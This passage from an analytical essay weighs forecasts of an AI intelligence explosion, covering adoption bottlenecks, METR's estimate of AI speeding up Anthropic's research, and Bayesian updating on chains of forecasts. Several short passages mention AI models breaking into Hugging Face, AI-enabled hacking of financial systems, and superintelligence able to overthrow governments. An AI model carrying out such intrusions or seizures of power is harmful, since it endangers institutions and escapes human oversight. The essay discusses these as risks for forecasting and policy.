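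Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do after the AI has written the code, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort of 0.25, close to the value Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. The gains disappear at the last step, when people use the software. New apps became more common in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

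A 30 percent rise in releases is still a large effect for tools only a few years old. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains may be larger, and contain little direct information about quality. Better models might also take over much of the reviewing. The study shows that bottlenecks have offset most of the gain so far, but it doesn't show how long they will last.

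### How the change could still be sudden

AI can spread much faster than electricity did. To use electricity, a factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild the factory, while a new AI model can reach everyone with an internet connection on the day of its release. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects on developers' work follow the timing of major model launches. So the first stages of Narayanan's route can be very quick, even if the last stage isn't.

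A sufficiently capable AI could also work on the bottlenecks. Unlike electricity, an AI system might plan a company's reorganisation, or run a new company that has nothing to reorganise. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises Jones and Tonetti's model on these grounds. In their model, new ideas improve all tasks together, so research can't concentrate on the tasks that hold the economy back, even though improving those would be the most profitable. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whom companies can add faster than the human population grows. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

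Growth could be much faster if the objections in Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) are right. The post forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, mainly on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects the claim that advanced AI will be slow to spread.

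Nordhaus gives an example of why the last steps of automation matter. When an airline goes from two pilots to one, output per pilot doubles, and when it goes from one to none, output per pilot becomes infinite. But an AI that can do every task still needs robots for the physical ones, and someone has to build them, power them and get permission to use them. AI might shorten each of these steps considerably, but it is hard to see how it could shorten all of them to a few days.

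Some of the most serious effects don't depend on wide adoption. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm. An economy needs all its essential parts to work, so an attacker only has to break one. His example is someone using an AI that excels at programming to hack the financial system. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone there having to adopt them first. Slow adoption could make such attacks worse, because every organisation has to strengthen its own defences while the attacker needs only one capable system.

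A single company or government might also gain a decisive lead by keeping its best AI to itself. It could use the system for hacking, weapons research or finance long before any change appeared in economic statistics. The lead would be decisive only if rivals couldn't copy the system, steal it or defend against it. Intelligence may also help less in some contests than in others. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Noahpinion, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because too much of the outcome depends on chance. That would limit what even a very intelligent system could plan, but it wouldn't stop the system from hacking a badly secured bank.

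### Does it matter whether there is an explosion?

In a later post on Noahpinion, Smith argues that steady progress could transform life about as much as an explosion. He points out that nobody considers AI's leap in mathematics over about three years an intelligence explosion.

Smith also doubts that smooth progress in AI would produce smooth economic change. Companies adopt a technology once it becomes good enough to pay for itself. Productivity in that line of work then rises rapidly for a short time, as studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines have found. He calls these episodes "little local Singularities".

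Whether AI's effects on individual industries add up to a sudden change depends on how close together they happen. Suppose an economy has 100 equal industries, and AI triples each one's output within two years of becoming good enough for it. If AI becomes good enough for two industries each year, they add about 4 percent of today's output annually, and the process takes about fifty years. If it becomes good enough for all 100 within five years, total output triples within seven. This example ignores the limits that slow industries place on the others. AI is more likely than electricity to affect many industries at once, because one model can do many kinds of work. But its abilities are still so uneven that it will probably become good enough for some industries years before others.

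Smith questions whether the debate about an explosion is useful. If one is possible, he says, halving the pace of AI progress would only delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He doesn't believe governments could stop progress completely, and he thinks safety research would fall behind as soon as an explosion began. But he accepts that if progress is steady, slowing it might let safety researchers catch up. So even by his reasoning, whether progress is explosive or steady matters for policy. It also matters to anyone who has to adapt, since institutions such as schools and courts can change far more in ten years than in six months.

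## What do forecasters expect, and how can the evidence be combined?

Forecasters have offered dates for a singularity since the 1960s, and some of their deadlines have already passed.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has about four years left. For more than twenty years, Kurzweil has given 2029 as his date for human-level AI, which is also still ahead. Elon Musk, by contrast, predicted AGI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026).

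Sceptics have a poor record when they name specific things AI can't do. AI systems now score near the maximum on several common-sense tests that once looked far out of reach. Forecasting is another example. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) updates its author's view from a year earlier that the best language models "still can't compete with the best human forecasters" on social and political questions, and judges that they are now close. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, although the article warns that recent tournaments were not strict head-to-head contests.

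Sceptics have better predicted what such successes would mean. Grant Sanderson correctly expected that an AI winning an olympiad gold medal would be just one more benchmark passed.

Panels of experts have also underestimated progress on benchmarks. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts gave an AI system an 8.6 percent chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, gave it 2.3 percent. The institute said in 2026 that the median expert on its current panel still seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

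Forecasters sometimes overestimate progress too. Respondents to a survey about 2025 expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, but it reached 81 percent. The same respondents underestimated the AI companies' revenue by about half.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed forecast of an intelligence explosion, also had a mixed first year. It described month by month how AI might automate its own development and reach superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for this, though their medians (the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance) were somewhat later. Marcus called the story "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

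In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. The predicted best score on SWE-bench Verified for mid-2025 was 85 percent, but the actual best was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. They estimated that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised that figure to 75 percent. At 65 percent, a year of predicted progress takes about eighteen months. They were grading their own predictions, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet.

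In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt assumed that METR's time horizon would double every 170 days, and calculated that AI would be able to complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability in about four years. METR has since estimated doubling times of 131 and 89 days, which would shorten this to about three and two years, respectively. According to thezvi, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

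### A median that keeps moving

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. The following table shows the median forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, and his colleague Eli Lifland after that revision.

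| Forecast made | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone, is an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on the world's best human researchers without AI.

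*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

By August the group preferred a different method, which starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) give a simple version in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain over working without AI doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain is the speed relative to working without AI, minus 1, so it has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

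The date depends heavily on how much AI already speeds up coding, which nobody has measured well. If AI made coding 1.2 times as fast, the gain would have to grow from 0.2 to 19, and the date would move to about May 2029. If it already made coding four times as fast, as Anthropic's engineers said, the date would be about September 2027.

The middle 80 percent of Lifland's August forecast ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Three months later, his median for a harder milestone was near the early end of that range.

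### The 1.7-fold speed-up

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced on 10 November that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their biggest single reason was METR's study of Anthropic, published five days earlier.

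They infer from it that AI now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, based on METR's estimates that the pace has doubled and that AI accounts for 80 percent of the speed-up. Three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November 2026 was less than 4 percent. The 1.7 figure puts Anthropic about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

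The figure of 1.7 is very uncertain. If AI's share is 80 percent, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.2 to 2.1. If the pace has doubled but AI caused only half of the acceleration, the speed-up from AI is 1.3. Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning about AI's share, so outsiders can't tell whether 80 percent is much more plausible than 50.

Lifland and colleagues estimated the arrival date in several ways, and some depend on the redacted evidence far more than others.

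| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff members' reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

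Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The first method depends on METR's estimate of the pace, which is based largely on benchmark scores, but not on its estimate of AI's share. The second and third use figures from Anthropic's staff and from the company's own ratings. The last method depends directly on the 80 percent figure and gives the earliest date. The dates agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the methods share much of their data, which comes from one company.

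The last method also treats a rough estimate as if it were exact. If you had given a speed-up of 1.7 or more a 4 percent chance, the odds against it would have been 24 to 1. METR's report would then have to be 24 times as likely with such a speed-up as without it to raise that chance even to 50 percent. If the report were ten times as likely, the chance would rise to 29 percent. Lifland and colleagues had other evidence, and their overall forecast is more cautious than the February date. But a result that was so unlikely under a model may mean that the model is wrong, and they say they reached no strong conclusions about where it went wrong.

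Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. In Greenblatt's model, experimental compute at twice its usual trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

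That alone wouldn't overturn METR's estimate. If experimental compute contributes a factor of 1.24 to a doubling, AI still has to contribute a factor of 1.6. For the two to matter equally, as Tadepalli expects, experimental compute would have to run at about three times its trend. Anthropic doesn't publish enough information to settle this.

Tadepalli also doubts that individual researchers have become as productive as METR's finding seems to require. He had earlier assumed a sevenfold gain, which by his calculation means a company would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI models. OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to avoid going back from its latest models to GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40 percent of their colleagues or 30 percent of their team's compute. Tadepalli converts this into a productivity gain of about 1.3 times and an overall speed-up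 of 1.10 to 1.12 times. But this covers only the gain over GPT-5.2, so the full gain from AI must be higher than 1.3 if GPT-5.2 helped at all.

His last piece of evidence is that Google DeepMind's newest Gemini models have done very well on benchmarks, although many people, including Tadepalli, had assumed OpenAI and Anthropic's better internal models would keep those two companies ahead. If AI assistance decided who leads, a company with weaker AI shouldn't be able to catch up.

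### Which event does each forecast date?

Forecasts that look contradictory often concern different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, without a slowdown | 1 in 3 within a year |
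| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | Median October 2032 |
| AI Impacts | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI, by agreement of most of the panel | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

Paul Christiano is an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within a year companies will produce AI much better than people at almost everything. Patel's summary of his view puts the chance at one in three. Christiano calls for a pause in research on better algorithms until security and safety catch up. thezvi says that, except for the timing, Christiano might have described much the same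 picture in 2016.

Patel's date comes from The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. In his response to the new forecasts, thezvi takes a near-term explosion seriously but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, though he would still be surprised to see nothing close to such a researcher by the end of 2028.

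Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, had about 1,900 forecasters on its question about general AI in July 2026. The question requires a single system to pass a two-hour conversation test against expert judges and assemble a model car with robotic hands, among other things. On a second question, about a "weakly general" system with no robotics, the median forecast was August 2028.

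The Forecasting Research Institute's median looks much later partly because its definition of AGI is demanding. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100. The median year of 2050 assumes they will, so the overall chance that they agree by 2050 is roughly 40 percent. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The institute surveyed its experts in April and May, before most of the results on ARC-AGI-3 and well before METR's study.

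Small changes in wording can have large effects on these surveys. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is just a collection of tasks. This 69-year gap suggests that respondents weren't giving considered dates, so the surveys mainly show that expert opinion varies widely.

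Forecasters have come to expect AGI sooner. According to TechBullion, Metaculus users thought in 2020 that AGI was about fifty years away, and by early 2026 their median forecast was 2033. Part of that change reflects evidence, and part may reflect forecasters copying one another.

### A chain of conditional probabilities

A single probability for "the singularity" doesn't show the reasons behind it. Two people's views are easier to compare if both split the question into steps and give each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of the whole sequence.

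The inputs below are illustrative and don't come from any real forecaster. However, the believer's outlook is broadly similar to the AI Futures Project's, and the sceptic's is broadly similar to Naam's or Narayanan's.

| Step | Believer | Sceptic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do all AI research by the end of 2030 | 85% | 25% | 3.4 |
| The feedback loop then exceeds its threshold | 75% | 30% | 2.5 |
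| No bottleneck or deliberate slowdown stops it before superintelligence | 65% | 40% | 1.6 |
| The world then changes within about two years | 70% | 15% | 4.7 |
| All four | 29% | 0.45% | 64 |

The two estimates differ by a factor of 64, and the last step contributes most to the gap. If the sceptic accepted only the believer's figure for the first step, the sceptic's total would rise from 0.45 to 1.5 percent. METR's study bears mostly on the first two steps, so even a perfect, unredacted version would leave the two estimates far apart.

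The result depends on which event they are arguing about. If the question is only whether an intelligence explosion occurs inside AI companies, the last step no longer counts. The believer's total becomes 41 percent and the sceptic's 3 percent, and automation by 2030 becomes the biggest source of disagreement. In late 2026, AI researchers mostly argue about this narrower event, while economists tend to argue about the last step.

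Tadepalli would put the main disagreement in the third step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that is superhuman at everything. He says METR's study has no bearing on whether this would happen quickly, because a shortage of data in other fields might prevent it. A sceptic who agrees could lower the figure for this step to 15 percent, and it would then matter almost as much as the last step.

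The third step also combines a technical question with a political one. The believer might multiply an 80 percent chance that no bottleneck intervenes by an 80 percent chance that nobody slows development down, and get about 65 percent. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. By early December, thezvi's *AI #197* had reported a second essay in which Amodei set out what AI legislation should include. The AI Futures Project and Christiano deliberately leave the political question out of their forecasts by assuming no slowdown, but a forecast of what will actually happen has to include it.

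Chains like this one are easy to misuse because almost anything looks improbable when divided into enough steps, especially if people forget that each step's probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. If AI did automate all AI research by 2030, the sceptic would have been wrong about something important, and perhaps should then think the later steps more likely too. With 50, 50 and 30 percent for the last three steps, the sceptic's total is 1.9 percent, four times as high as before. The chain also covers only one route. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, for example, economic feedback can produce explosive growth even where the feedback loop within software is too weak.

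Someone who finds the believer and the sceptic equally credible should average their final answers, which gives about 15 percent. Averaging their estimates for each step and then multiplying those averages gives only 6 percent. The second method treats the steps as unrelated, but the two disagree because they have different views of how AI works. If the believer is right about one step, that is a reason to trust the believer's estimates for the other steps more.

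### Why a failed test may count for little

New evidence should change these numbers according to how well each side predicted it. The standard method is to multiply the current odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true.

Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that AI will automate AI research by 2030, and then a new model gives a foolish answer to a question about melting ice. This is weaker evidence against the forecast than a sceptic may think, because people who expect an intelligence explosion soon also expect mistakes like this one. *AI 2027*, for example, predicted that the agents of 2025 would be unreliable and that social media would fill with stories of tasks they had hilariously bungled.

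Suppose the probability of such a failure is 90 percent if AI research will be automated by 2030, and 95 percent if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95. Observing the failure would then change even odds to 0.95 to 1, lowering the probability of automation by 2030 from 50 to 49 percent. Ten independent failures would lower it to 37 percent, but ten trick questions put to the same model mostly repeat the same evidence.

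One failure on a task closer to research could count for more than ten silly answers. For example, human graders might still reject every paper that AI agents write on unpublished questions at the end of 2028. If the probability of this is 20 percent on the first hypothesis and 80 percent on the second, the ratio is 0.25, and the probability of the first hypothesis drops from 50 to 20 percent.

A sceptic can reasonably dispute the 90 percent figure. If automating research requires reliable common sense, these failures should become rare as 2030 approaches, and each later one would be stronger evidence. The argument then depends on how much common sense AI research needs, which we can't learn from trick questions.

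The same reasoning applies to successes. In late November, thezvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic had cut the formal proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof stands, it is historic. But after the autumn's run of proofs, someone who doubts that AI can choose good research questions would probably have expected more proofs, so this one should change that person's mind much less than the first ones did.

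### Observations that would move each side

The most useful observations are those that the believer and the sceptic would predict differently. The table lists some for each step in the chain.

| Step | Would raise the sceptic's estimate | Would lower the believer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI research is automated | A company keeps up its pace with far fewer researchers | Agents still abandon good ideas within hours at the end of 2028 |
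| The loop exceeds its threshold | Yearly gains in capability keep growing while compute grows at its usual rate | Staff report ever larger productivity gains, but the pace stays flat |
| Nothing stops it | Models improve just as fast in fields where no program can check the answers | Mathematics and coding race ahead while those fields stall, or governments enforce a limit |
| The world changes quickly | National output grows by more than 5 percent two years in a row | AI that can do most desk work is on sale for two years, and growth stays near 2 percent |

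Companies could produce much of this evidence themselves. Anthropic's promised analysis of the acceleration would be far more informative if it separated the effect of AI from that of experimental compute. A company could also withhold its best model from randomly chosen teams for a month and compare their results with everyone else's, which would avoid relying on self-reported productivity. In November OpenAI published how the perplexity of its base models has changed over time and proposed using it to monitor the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Unlike a benchmark score, it has no 100 percent ceiling, but it measures only pretraining and would miss most of what reinforcement learning adds.

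If 2027 passes without a dramatic change, some people will say that it discredits everyone who thought one possible. In *AI #194*, thezvi compares this to the credibility the forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016, after he gave Donald Trump a real chance and others gave him almost none. To calculate such a loss, suppose you trust two forecasters equally, and one gives a 35 percent chance to AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 while the other gives 1 percent. If it doesn't arrive by then, your trust in the first should fall from 50 to 40 percent, or to 26 percent if the first had said 65 percent. If it does arrive, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 35 to 1, or by 65 to 1 with the higher forecast. A deliberate slowdown would make the result much less informative, since the first forecaster might have been right about what would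 happen without one.
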